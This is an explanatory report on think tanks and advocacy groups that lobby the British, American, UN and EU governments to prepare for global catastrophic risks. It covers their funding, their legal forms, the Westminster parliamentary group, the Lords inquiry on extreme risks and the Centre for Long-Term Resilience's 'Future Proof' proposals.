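# Organizations that lobby governments to prepare for global catastrophes

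## Who the advocates are and how they work

Since about 2013, a small set of think tanks, lobbying groups and campaign funds has tried to get governments to plan for disasters larger than any today's officials have managed: pandemics far deadlier than Covid-19, nuclear war, and accidents or attacks involving powerful new technology. The groups work mainly in London, Washington, Geneva and Brussels. Most of their money comes from a handful of donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most for the money or time spent.

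### The risks and the ideas behind the work

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back human civilization across the world. Congress put nearly the same definition into law in December 2022, and it is now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code. The same law defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Philosophers use that term more broadly. In 2002, Nick Bostrom, who coined it, also included any outcome that would leave people alive but permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential.

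Researchers disagree about how large a disaster has to be. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, settle on the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, or a change in humanity's future course, and concede that the number is arbitrary. The Black Death meets the 10% threshold. Covid-19, which killed seven million people, or perhaps 20 million on higher estimates, falls far short, as does the 1918 influenza, which killed 5.4% of the world's population on the highest estimate. The American statute contains no number, so an official could reasonably call Covid-19 a global catastrophe in the legal sense. Its broader phrase, "global catastrophic and existential threats", covers anything that may cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, a much lower bar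 than extinction. Such loose wording probably suits an emergency-management agency, which can add the subject to planning it already does.

British advocates mostly use the term "extreme risks" when they talk to officials. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that focuses mainly on the British government, defines these on its *About* page as high-impact threats with global reach, and compares preparing for them to an insurance policy.

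Much of this work draws on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. On that view, extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most people but leaves survivors, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He thought the most likely cause was artificial intelligence (AI) that does not share human goals, at about one in ten. These estimates are judgments, and Ord considers them very uncertain. Sundaram and Mani contrast his figure for volcanoes, one in 10,000, with an estimate of one in six that Mani had published with a colleague. The comparison is loose, because the higher figure is the chance of an eruption big enough to threaten civilization,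 while Ord's is the chance that an eruption permanently ends humanity's prospects.

People can support better pandemic defenses without being longtermists. In *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argued both that some measures pass a simple cost-benefit test and that safeguarding the long-term future is among the most important things anyone can work on.

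### Why governments neglect these risks

Even if some of these measures would pay for themselves, governments neglect them partly because a disaster is unlikely to strike during any one term. If a disaster has a 1% chance of striking in any one year, the chance over a five-year parliament is about 5%. Roughly nineteen in twenty governments that spend money on preparation will therefore leave office with no visible benefit from it, while their opponents can point to hospitals the money could have built.

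The benefits also go largely to people who have no vote. A country that pays to detect a new virus early protects its neighbors as well, and most of the people who would gain from averting extinction are not yet alive. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, whom Sundaram and Mani cite, describe reducing such risks as a global public good, and each state has a reason to wait for others to pay for a public good. The future victims of an unknown pathogen also cannot find one another and write to their representatives, as patients with a rare disease can, because nobody knows who they are.

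Boyd and Wilson add a psychological cause: people who have survived every danger so far tend to expect to survive the next one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience puts more weight on ministers' daily work, in which urgent business pushes out important business whoever is in office.

Governments neglect some hazards less than others, however. A treaty banning biological weapons has been in force since 1975, and nuclear powers have negotiated over their arsenals for decades. Sundaram and Mani count both hazards among the better governed. But governments tend to handle each hazard separately, and Sundaram and Mani find it unclear whether existing arrangements cover the most extreme scenarios at all. Much of the advocacy aims to fill those gaps.

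### How a subject reaches the agenda

Agenda setting is how officials come to treat a problem as one that government must act on. The best-known account is by John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied US health and transportation policy. He defined an agenda as the list of subjects that officials and the people around them take seriously at a given time. Subjects can also drop off the list. *Global health in the European Union* uses Kingdon's model to explain why global health gained attention in Brussels up to a high-level event in 2010 and then lost momentum.

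In Kingdon's model, three streams run more or less independently. Officials notice problems through statistics or a shock. Proposals circulate among specialists, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. Politics shifts with elections, public mood and the balance between parties. When the three line up, a policy window opens for a short time, and somebody has to push a proposal through it. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. *Understanding political priority development for public health issues in Turkey* quotes him as saying that they invest their time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in a cause.

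Covid-19 fits the model well. Specialists had warned of pandemics long before 2020 and had proposals ready. The outbreak made the problem one that ministers could not put off, and public alarm changed the politics. It also created an opening for related issues. *How Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Increase Salience of Intimate Partner Violence* applies the model to domestic violence. Earlier windows had closed quickly. According to *Mandating influenza vaccinations for health care workers*, the SARS outbreak and the H1N1 influenza pandemic both gave advocates of compulsory vaccination an opening, but the public lost interest when H1N1 turned out to be mild.

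The practical lesson of the policy-window model for advocates is to have the policy text written before a shock comes. The model is less useful for judging anyone's influence, because analysts usually identify a window after a policy has passed, and several groups may have lobbied during the same window.

### Legal forms

An advocate's legal form partly determines what it may do when there is a chance to influence policy. "Think tank" describes a body that studies policy and makes recommendations, whatever its legal form. In Britain such a body may be a registered charity, which can campaign for a change in the law that serves its charitable purpose but cannot exist for a political purpose or support a party. A non-profit company without charitable status has more freedom. The lobbying register that Parliament created in 2014 covers consultants who lobby for paying clients, so a think tank's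 own staff do not appear on it.

A Swiss association exists once its written statutes show the intention to form one. Most don't have to register with the state, and they may take political positions. A Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, has no members, and a board controls it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank on emerging technology, is a *stichting*. Steven Schuurman, the technology entrepreneur who co-founded it, chairs the board, according to its *Our Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025).

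American law sets more precise limits. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity, named for a section of the tax code, may deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Under an optional spending test, a charity with a budget of $2 million may spend up to $250,000 a year on lobbying, and the largest charities may spend up to $1 million. These charities may not support or oppose candidates. Lobbying here means urging a position on particular legislation. Nonpartisan analysis and technical advice that a committee requests in writing do not count, so a think tank can spend a great deal of time with congressional staff and stay well under its limit.

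A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and do some electoral work, as long as elections are not its main activity, but its donors get no tax deduction. Money meant mainly for elections goes through political committees. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums if it acts independently of candidates, and it must report its donors. A hybrid PAC can do the same and can also give limited sums directly to campaigns from a separate account. Advocates who want all of these options therefore set up several entities.

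### Methods, from briefings to campaign money

Much of the advocates' daily work is explaining things to officials. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva non-profit that deals with the United Nations, was built around this task. Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert (2021) argued in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* that research groups already supplied information on catastrophic risks, and that their institute would help policymakers use it. This work is usually called capacity building, which means training, advising and connecting officials so that they can handle a subject, rather than pressing them for one decision. *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on the digital policy site Digital Watch, lists a three-part briefing series on AI for diplomatic missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, and live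 demonstrations of AI systems. In practice, teaching and pressing overlap, and the institute also responded to successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, and recommended designs for a new UN scientific panel on AI.

Parliamentary committees offer a more public route. They invite written submissions and usually publish them, which puts an outsider's argument on the record for officials to answer. Sundaram and four other researchers submitted evidence in 2021 to a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning. In Brussels, consultations serve the same purpose, and groups sometimes respond to them together or publish jointly. The Centre for Future Generations published the briefing *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025* with the Swiss think tank Pour Demain and three other organizations.

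In a secondment, an organization lends an employee to a ministry. The ministry gains expertise, and the lender learns how decisions are made there and whom to contact. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience describes its expertise as "extra hands" for government, and its co-founders had worked in government themselves. According to their profiles from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Angus Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, and Sophie Dannreuther had worked across seven departments.

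Lobbying in the strict sense starts when an advocate asks a legislator for a vote or a clause in a bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* endorsed a bill by Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters on preparing for global catastrophic risks. Global Shield, in Washington, lobbies on catastrophic risk as a whole, with a strategy for each country. Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* grant page names the United States and Australia as the group's first targets. Idealist's *Global Shield* profile calls Global Shield the world's first international advocacy organization devoted to reducing global catastrophic risk, which is true only if "advocacy" is read narrowly, because the Simon Institute had worked on the same risks in Geneva since 2021.

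Spending on election campaigns is an American method. The network around Guarding Against Pandemics used it most. Gabe Bankman-Fried ran that lobbying group, and his brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, helped fund it.

### The funders and the main organizations

A few funders appear throughout this report. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. EA Funds pools donations from supporters of effective altruism. Both the Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the Simon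 Institute by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* entry. In nuclear policy, the MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago philanthropy outside the effective altruism movement, was more important than these funders until it withdrew from the field.

Founders Pledge raises money from company founders who promise to give away part of what they earn when they sell their firms. It also starts projects. According to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, when staff see a gap, they look for a team, help design the agenda and provide the first money. Global Shield is one result, and Founders Pledge reported its launch among its work of 2023.

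The field is geographically narrow. Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the academic literature that Sundaram and Mani counted. They write that no institution in Asia or Africa works explicitly on these risks, though their appendix includes centers at Kyoto and Peking universities. One exception to the northern pattern is Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works in Spanish. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* lists the group's three subjects for Latin America and Spain as food security, pandemic detection and AI regulation.

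Founding dates in this field are often approximate, because groups change their names or start work long after they register. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was previously called Alpenglow, and Stauffer and Seifert still used that name in 2021. The Centre for Future Generations launched in March 2021 as the International Center for Future Generations, began operating a year later and opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023, according to its *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023).

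| Organization | Place | Founded | Risks covered | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge, UK | 2011 | All global catastrophic risks | University research, evidence to Parliament |
| Future of Life Institute | United States | 2014 | Mainly AI; also nuclear and biological | Public campaigns, grants, lobbying |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | By 2021 | AI, biological risk, government risk management | Advice to officials |
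| Guarding Against Pandemics | Washington | By 2021 | Pandemics | Lobbying, with allied campaign funds |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Geneva | 2021 | All at first; AI since 2023 | Training diplomats, comments on UN drafts |
| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | 2021 | AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology, climate interventions | Foresight studies, briefings, consultation responses |
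| Global Shield | Washington | 2023 | All global catastrophic risks | Lobbying, country by country |

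## First attempts to interest governments in existential risk, 2013 to 2020

Academics raised existential risk with officials before any of the lobbying groups existed, at first mostly by writing reports. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University, convened a Commission for Future Generations with 19 prominent members. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired it. After a year of work, the commission launched its report, *Now for the Long Term*, in London in October 2013. The school presented it as a call for a shake-up of politics and business.

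Most of the proposals dealt with climate change, inequality, corporate practices and chronic disease, not with events that could end civilization. The best known was a "C20-C30-C40 Coalition", which The Kurzweil Library's *Break gridlock on global challenges or risk an unstable future, says report* (2013) describes as an alliance of G20 countries, 30 companies and 40 cities to act on climate change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Looking Past the Inbox* (2013) called the commission's report a welcome exception among reports by eminent people, most of which it considered thin. A year after the launch, the Oxford Martin School's *Taking action now, for the long term* (2014) reported well over a million online visits to the text. But the coalition does not appear to have formed. The commissioners were independent, so no minister had to answer them. One of them, the astronomer Martin Rees,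 also sat in the House of Lords, and in 2020 he turned to a parliamentary procedure that ministers normally answer in writing.

### Oxford researchers and the Finnish foreign ministry

The Global Priorities Project tried to give officials something more specific. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research center at Oxford, ran it jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to the effective altruism movement. Researchers in this circle already had some influence in the British government, whose chief scientific adviser had included a chapter on existential risk in his 2014 annual report.

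One of the project's policy papers, from 2016, concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or deadly to study it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie argued that laboratories or their funders should pay for the risk they impose on everyone else, for example by buying liability insurance. If an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the fair premium would be $10 million, and a funder could decide whether the knowledge was worth that much. The US government instead had experts review risky projects case by case when it lifted a pause on funding such work in December 2017.

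The project's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, written with the Swedish-based Global Challenges Foundation, was aimed at a wider audience. It used the threshold of a tenth of the world's population that Sundaram and Mani later adopted. It recommended that the World Health Organization and national governments plan for much worse pandemics, and that nuclear powers keep reducing the chance of an accidental launch. Journalists were more interested in a figure it quoted, a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, which compounds to about 9.5% over a century. News stories compared this with the chance of dying in a car crash. The figure came from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, where it was an assumption for weighing future costs against present ones, not an estimate based on evidence. There is no sign that any government changed its plans because of the publication.

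The Oxford researchers had closer contact with Finland's government than with any other. Its foreign ministry sponsored them to bring existential risk into diplomatic networks. They held a full-day workshop in Helsinki with several Finnish agencies and then, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, met with officials in policy planning and arms control and had meetings at the Office of the President. Finding good requests to make of governments had proved hard at an earlier workshop, where participants often gave lower ratings to objectives that addressed existential risk directly, such as persuading a large country to hold six months of food and fertilizer. The institute suspected that this was either because the participants' expertise was skewed or because the field was immature.

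The resulting report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, appeared in early 2017. John Halstead, who co-wrote it, told the student newspaper Cherwell that it aimed to suggest things diplomats could do (*World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report*, 2017). Over 50 researchers and policymakers helped choose its three proposals from more than 100 produced at three workshops (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). The first was to develop rules for research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale. The second was for countries to plan and rehearse together for severe engineered pandemics. The third was to build international support for reducing existential risk, for example through a declaration on the present generation's responsibilities (University of Oxford).

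None of these proposals became policy in the years that followed. In 2019 Switzerland proposed a resolution asking the UN Environment Assembly to look into the governance of geoengineering, and withdrew it when countries could not agree. UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, but it came out of a process the UN Secretary-General started in 2021, and the idea of such a declaration was older than the Oxford proposal. Finland had paid for the advice and provided access to officials in Helsinki, but it does not seem to have promoted the proposals abroad.

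### A parliamentary group in Westminster

In October 2017, Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. The idea came from a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees had co-founded. Such a group was the first of the paper's seven recommendations, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development. The others included an assessment of long-term risks for all legislation and an expert panel to advise policymakers.

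An all-party group is an informal club of members of both Houses who share an interest. Parliament registers it but gives it no powers or budget. It has to hold events and keep a list of members, and outside charities or companies often pay for its staff. Students and volunteers ran this one until March 2019, when Sam Hilton, a former civil servant from the effective altruism movement, took over with Caroline Baylon, who had a background in defense and foresight. The chair was Bambos Charalambous, a Labour MP, and the co-chair was Lord Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine.

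*APPG on Future Generations impact report* (Hilton, posting as weeatquince, 2020) put the cost of running the group from March 2019 to May 2020 at about £38,000, for roughly one full-time post. The funders were the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hilton compared the job to that of a personal assistant who also sets the direction. Staff invited speakers, wrote drafts, booked rooms and found opportunities for parliamentarians, who then did the public work. Membership grew from 23 to 75, and attendance at the annual meeting from eight to more than 50.

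The staff spent about a quarter of their time, the largest share, on Lord Bird's campaign for a law modeled on the Welsh act of 2015, which had created a commissioner to speak for future generations. Seventy MPs elected in 2019 had signed a pledge to support it, including Boris Johnson, then prime minister. But his government told the Lords that it could not support the bill as it stood, and the bill has not become law. Politicians of every party could sign the pledge without political risk, so it is weak evidence of support. The staff spent another fifth of their time on an inquiry into long-term policymaking, with interviews and evidence sessions, but never published it.

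The group depended on one or two people. Hilton stepped back in early 2021 after failing to raise money to expand. Baylon later ran it alone and moved its work toward defense and Ukraine. When a family emergency took her abroad in 2024, nobody replaced her. The group lost its registration that March and registered again in November 2025.

### Who brought about the Lords inquiry

In a 2020 account, Hilton claimed that the group, working with Rees and with the support of 16 other members, had led the House of Lords to commit to a committee on how Britain prepares for extreme risks. Hilton added that such an investigation would probably not have happened otherwise, because "no one else was calling for this". Parts of this account can be checked against the parliamentary record.

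Peers propose subjects for special inquiries, which normally last a year, and the Lords Liaison Committee chooses among them. In spring 2020 it had 24 proposals and expected to pick four (Liaison Committee, *A Covid-19 Committee*). In April it paused the process and recommended a committee on the pandemic instead. The Liaison Committee shortlisted Rees's proposal on 17 June (Liaison Committee, *Decisions Document*, 2020) and questioned him on 13 July.

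Rees asked the House of Lords Liaison Committee to multiply the likelihood of such disasters by their consequences, as an insurer would (transcript, *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21*, 2020). This gave a premium of billions or tens of billions of pounds, and he called current spending "peanuts in comparison". He did not base his case on extinction or the rights of future generations. He reported that 21 peers were interested. Earl Howe, for the Conservatives, worried that the inquiry would overlap with a joint committee already investigating biosecurity, and Rees agreed to exclude the handling of Covid-19. The House approved the inquiry on 29 July. Lord McFall, who chaired the Liaison Committee, named Rees as its proposer and called the subject "highly pertinent given our current circumstances", according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a site that republishes the official record.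 When peers debated the finished inquiry in January 2023, its chair, Lord Arbuthnot, also said it originated with Rees (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

None of these three men mentioned the parliamentary group when they described where the idea came from, but Hilton's claim to have helped is still believable. Peers make proposals in their own names, and the people who draft the letters and collect the signatures go unnamed. Rees sponsored the group's staff in Parliament, and his Cambridge center hosted them. Hilton also writes that about three-quarters of the work on the request took place before June, which fits the timetable.

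The claim that nobody else was asking is harder to accept, because Rees had been warning about such disasters since his book *Our Final Century* in 2003, 21 peers had expressed interest, and FDSD had gathered more than 30 peers behind a related proposal for a permanent committee on future generations. Hilton also wrote that the group had "to a reasonable degree" set the inquiry's agenda, so that it would cover global risks. The House gave the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning a narrower task, to consider risk assessment and planning "in the context of disruptive national hazards" (*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2021), though its members did take up international cooperation, as Rees had asked.

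Five years later, in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), Hilton credited the group with half of the outside work behind both the Lords committee and the government's promise in March 2021 to review its approach to risk assessment. He estimated a 67% chance that the two results together would not have happened without the group. These are one insider's judgments, and the retrospective dates the Lords committee's confirmation to April 2020, but the Liaison Committee paused the process that month. For the Lords committee alone, 67% looks high. It implies that Rees, with a university center behind him and a pandemic under way, would probably not have made a successful proposal without one full-time helper.

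Donors nevertheless heard about the success. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* listed it in the group's track record, more carefully worded as the group having "supported" Rees. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, then recommended the group on the basis of Founders Pledge's evaluation, so both recommendations rested on one assessment. Hilton himself, however, warned that the success might be largely luck and admitted that no law or policy had yet changed. He expected some change to follow because government implements about 40% of select committee recommendations, but that figure comes from a study of House of Commons committees.

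In the 2025 retrospective, Hilton also scaled back some of his earlier claims. The APPG for Future Generations had claimed credit in its second impact report for the Scottish government's plans for a future generations commissioner. Scotland still had no commissioner at the end of 2025. Hilton cut the group's share of the credit from 95% to 45% because other organizations had kept pressing the government.

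### Early work in the United States

In the United States, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 as a small think tank that treated global catastrophic risks as one field. Their early work was closer to risk analysis than to lobbying. In 2013, with Kelly Hostetler, they published a model of how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack. The model combined the rate of false alarms, the chance that one would occur during a crisis and the chance that leaders would launch in response. It was meant to help officials compare ways of lowering the risk, but analysts have good data on almost none of these quantities.

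In 2015 Baum argued that nuclear powers should cut their arsenals until a war could no longer cause a nuclear winter, the long global cooling that smoke from burning cities might bring. He considered other weapons that could preserve deterrence, including non-contagious biological weapons. Specialists in biological arms control objected because an international treaty bans biological weapons. In another paper that year, he recommended promoting measures against catastrophe by pointing to their more immediate benefits, as later advocates often did. Neither the nuclear model nor the arsenal proposal appears to have changed American policy.

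The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense had much better access to government. Its co-chairs were Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, and it worked on the familiar problem of biological attacks and outbreaks. In April 2015, Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 for the panel's initial activities, one of Open Philanthropy's first major grants in biosecurity. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, funded the grant, reasoning that government spent heavily on biosecurity while philanthropists spent little and left useful work unfunded. The panel held four meetings and published its recommendations that October, calling for the vice president to lead on biodefense and for a single national strategy to replace scattered plans.

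Congress ordered such a strategy in December 2016, and the Trump administration published one in September 2018, with the health secretary in charge instead of the vice president. The panel had publicly asked for the strategy and lobbied for it, so it has the strongest claim to influence in this early period, although biodefense already had committees, budgets and allies in Congress. Open Philanthropy gave the panel another $500,000 in 2017, $2.6 million in January 2018 and $2.97 million in February 2020, bringing its support, including the first grant, to about $7.7 million in five years. The 2018 grant alone was roughly fifty times what the Westminster group spent in the 15 months to May 2020.

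### People and contacts that carried over

The Global Priorities Project closed, but its staff stayed in the field. Snyder-Beattie moved to Open Philanthropy, where he handled the 2020 grant to the biodefense panel. Halstead went to Founders Pledge. Haydn Belfield, who also co-wrote the diplomacy report, went to the Cambridge center and helped the parliamentary group from there. Rumtin Sepasspour, who later co-founded Global Shield, was also affiliated with that center.

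The Westminster group's introductions may have mattered as much as its campaigns. Hilton reports that it introduced Cambridge researchers to a Cabinet Office team, biosecurity academics to interested Conservative MPs, and Alpenglow to civil servants. He asked contacts whether the group had helped their work and 18 said yes, but he did not press everyone to reply, so the survey does not measure how many found it useless.

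The vocabulary changed too. By Hilton's count, the phrase "future generations" appeared in parliamentary debates about two and a half times as often as before the group existed, partly because of Lord Bird's bill. Ministers did not take up the bill. The Lords committee called its subject "extreme risks", and Alpenglow used the same language with officials. By the summer of 2020, Alpenglow was already handling the government side of the campaign on risk management.

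## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and British resilience policy

Alpenglow was then about eight months old. The company dates from 11 November 2019, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, an entry on a business-data site, and it has no shareholders. The official register entry, Companies House's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, shows Angus Mercer as the only director until February 2020. Sophie Dannreuther, his co-founder, joined the board in December 2020. By June 2021 the two were publishing as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, although the company kept its old name. They had begun a few weeks before the first reports of Covid-19, but the pandemic probably explains why ministers took an interest so soon.

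Both founders had worked close to ministers. Mercer, a lawyer by training, helped run a public affairs consultancy before writing speeches in the development secretary's office (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk). Dannreuther's last government post was strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments and oversees the national risk assessment. While in government she co-founded HIPE, a network that helps civil servants do the most good with their careers (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk). Researchers provided the scientific knowledge. Cassidy Nelson, who worked on biosecurity at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jade Leung, who worked on the governance of AI, joined the board in March 2020.

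The Centre's main service is to connect such researchers with officials. EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists workshops, placements of experts inside government, and red-teaming, in which outsiders look for weak points in a policy before it is final. Private donors, mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pay for the work. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2023) counted nine staff and gave examples of their more public work, such as oral evidence to a parliamentary committee on national security, help with an Institute for Government report on extreme risks, and opinion pieces in the *Financial Times* and elsewhere.

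Private advice on drafting is much harder to trace. Founders Pledge credits the Centre with recommendations in the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, but departments do not usually disclose whose wording they used. Outsiders can compare the Centre's proposals with what the government published and check who else made the same proposals.

### What "Future Proof" asked for

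*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) contains the Centre's clearest list of requests. The Centre released it on 2 June 2021 with eight contributors, most of them from Oxford and Cambridge. Less than three months earlier, the government had published its Integrated Review, a ten-year plan for security, defense, development and foreign policy. The review promised a national resilience strategy and an external check on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the classified assessment of major risks from which officials draw the public National Risk Register. It also named "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" as a concern, so ministers had accepted the subject before the Centre made its case in public. In a launch statement carried by the Future of Humanity Institute, Mercer listed three documents the government was already committed to writing, on AI, resilience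 and biosecurity, and urged ministers to put extreme risks at the center of each.

The report's format suited officials preparing for a spending review. Ord and colleagues used a traffic-light scale to rate how much attention the government gave each subject, and biosecurity got the worst rating, between amber and red. They proposed actions for the next 12 months and estimated the cost of many of them. They left out climate change and nuclear weapons because policymakers already gave those more attention. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) said leaders around the world should read the report.

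The annual costs they gave add up to about £53 million, of which £35 million would buy computing power for AI safety research and other socially useful work. They compared spending on this scale with the £339 billion rise in official forecasts of the 2020–21 deficit during the pandemic. On those figures, the package would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another loss that large by about one in 6,000. Their summary table does not estimate how much any of the measures would reduce risk, so the comparison shows only that the package would cost little relative to such a loss.

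The main institutional proposal came from a method that banks and other large companies use, known as the three lines of defense. Ord had worked it out in a paper for the Future of Humanity Institute, Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*. Applied to government, it has three parts:

- Units of two to six civil servants in the relevant departments would manage particular extreme risks day to day. One might sit in the business department and work on protecting the electricity grid from solar storms and cyberattacks.
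- An Office of Risk Management, under a government Chief Risk Officer, would assign each risk to a minister and check that the plans were good enough.
- A National Extreme Risks Institute, independent of ministers and accountable to Parliament, would audit the whole system. Ord and colleagues wanted it to have an endowment, so that a later government could not starve it of money.

They expected critics to say that this would create another isolated institution. They answered that the government's main problem was accountability, because departments could neglect a risk without anyone at the center noticing. As a cheaper fallback, they proposed that the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, take on the auditing role without the specialist expertise.

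On biosecurity, *Future Proof*, the Centre's 2021 report, recommended making one body responsible for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, ideally a new national center. It proposed a £3 million prize for the first team to turn raw genetic sequence data from a patient's sample into results a doctor could use, a method that might identify an unknown virus in its first few victims. It also proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring together government, universities and companies, and called for all companies that synthesize DNA to check that customers' orders did not include parts of a dangerous pathogen.

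Ord and colleagues also wanted the Treasury to lower its discount rate, which makes future costs and benefits count for less than present ones. At the standard 3.5% a year, £100 billion of damage 30 years from now counts as about £36 billion today. They wanted the Treasury to stop discounting benefits merely because they come later.

In July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible for resilience, said that government needed to follow the work of organizations like the Oxford institute. Within days, Ord and Dannreuther welcomed her remarks in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. In February 2022 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge center, joined Ord and Mercer in publishing a paper with almost the same title, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer 2022). The paper asked the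 government to lengthen the NSRA's time horizon "well beyond two years", adopt the three lines of defense and create a National Centre for Biosecurity. Britain would then persuade other countries to appoint their own chief risk officers, and work toward a treaty. The version on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk compares the Chief Risk Officer to an orchestra's conductor, who need not be able to play the solos.

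### The Lords committee and the government's answer

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which Rees had proposed, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021, before that joint paper. The committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. It concluded that the government's risk assessment was too secretive, took too little account of long-term and cascading risks, and was biased against unlikely events with severe effects. Like the Centre, the committee wanted a government Chief Risk Officer, who would head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. According to the press notice on WiredGov, the office would produce independent analysis of how prepared the country was.

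People close to the Centre contributed to the inquiry. Ord submitted his plan as written evidence (Ord, in *Three lines of defence*). Nelson, who was on the Centre's board, and Piers Millett, who helped write the biosecurity chapter of "Future Proof", both testified. Millett told the peers that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions. Two members of the committee, Rees and the former defense secretary Des Browne, had endorsed "Future Proof" in its opening pages. However, the peers did not adopt Ord's plan wholesale. They thought the right response to unpredictable risks was general resilience across society, and most of their proposals concerned secrecy, local emergency planning, business and volunteers.

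The government replied in March 2022 and accepted all but two of the committee's recommendations, at least in principle. That December it published the UK Government Resilience Framework, which created a Head of Resilience, a Resilience Directorate in the Cabinet Office and a ministerial subcommittee of the National Security Council, and promised an annual statement to Parliament. Lucy Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords in January 2023 that the government had accepted nearly all of the recommendations in whole or in part, but had "not chosen to establish a new body" (Parallel Parliament). The government had evidently accepted the committee's main institutional proposal in principle without carrying it out.

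The minister argued that each risk already has a lead department, so everyone knows who is responsible, and that existing parliamentary committees can hold those departments to account. The record from Covid-19 counts against this argument. In November 2021 the National Audit Office had found limited oversight of departments' plans and a failure to learn from exercises, and the Lords committee had heard that some departments did almost no planning for a pandemic, which the government itself ranked among its gravest risks. Still, a Chief Risk Officer with the power to hold cabinet ministers to account would fit awkwardly into a system in which ministers answer to Parliament. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* partly addressed this difficulty by suggesting that the Head of Resilience could do the job, reporting to a ministerial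 committee, ideally chaired by the prime minister, and to the head of an independent institute.

| Proposal from the Centre and its co-authors | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the NSRA to capture extreme risks, with a horizon well beyond two years | Overhauled it in 2022, with a main horizon of five years; now assesses long-running "chronic" risks separately | Adopted in part |
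| Government Chief Risk Officer over the three lines of defense | Appointed a Head of Resilience with a directorate | Refused, with a weaker post instead |
| Independent National Extreme Risks Institute | Relied on existing parliamentary committees (2023) | Refused |
| Annual review of progress, a designated minister and a select committee | Annual statement to Parliament and a ministerial subcommittee | Adopted in part |
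| Permanent red team to run frequent exercises | Promised to revive the national exercise program | Adopted in part |
| National Centre for Biosecurity | Declined a parliamentary committee's version in March 2021; the 2023 strategy did not create one | Refused |
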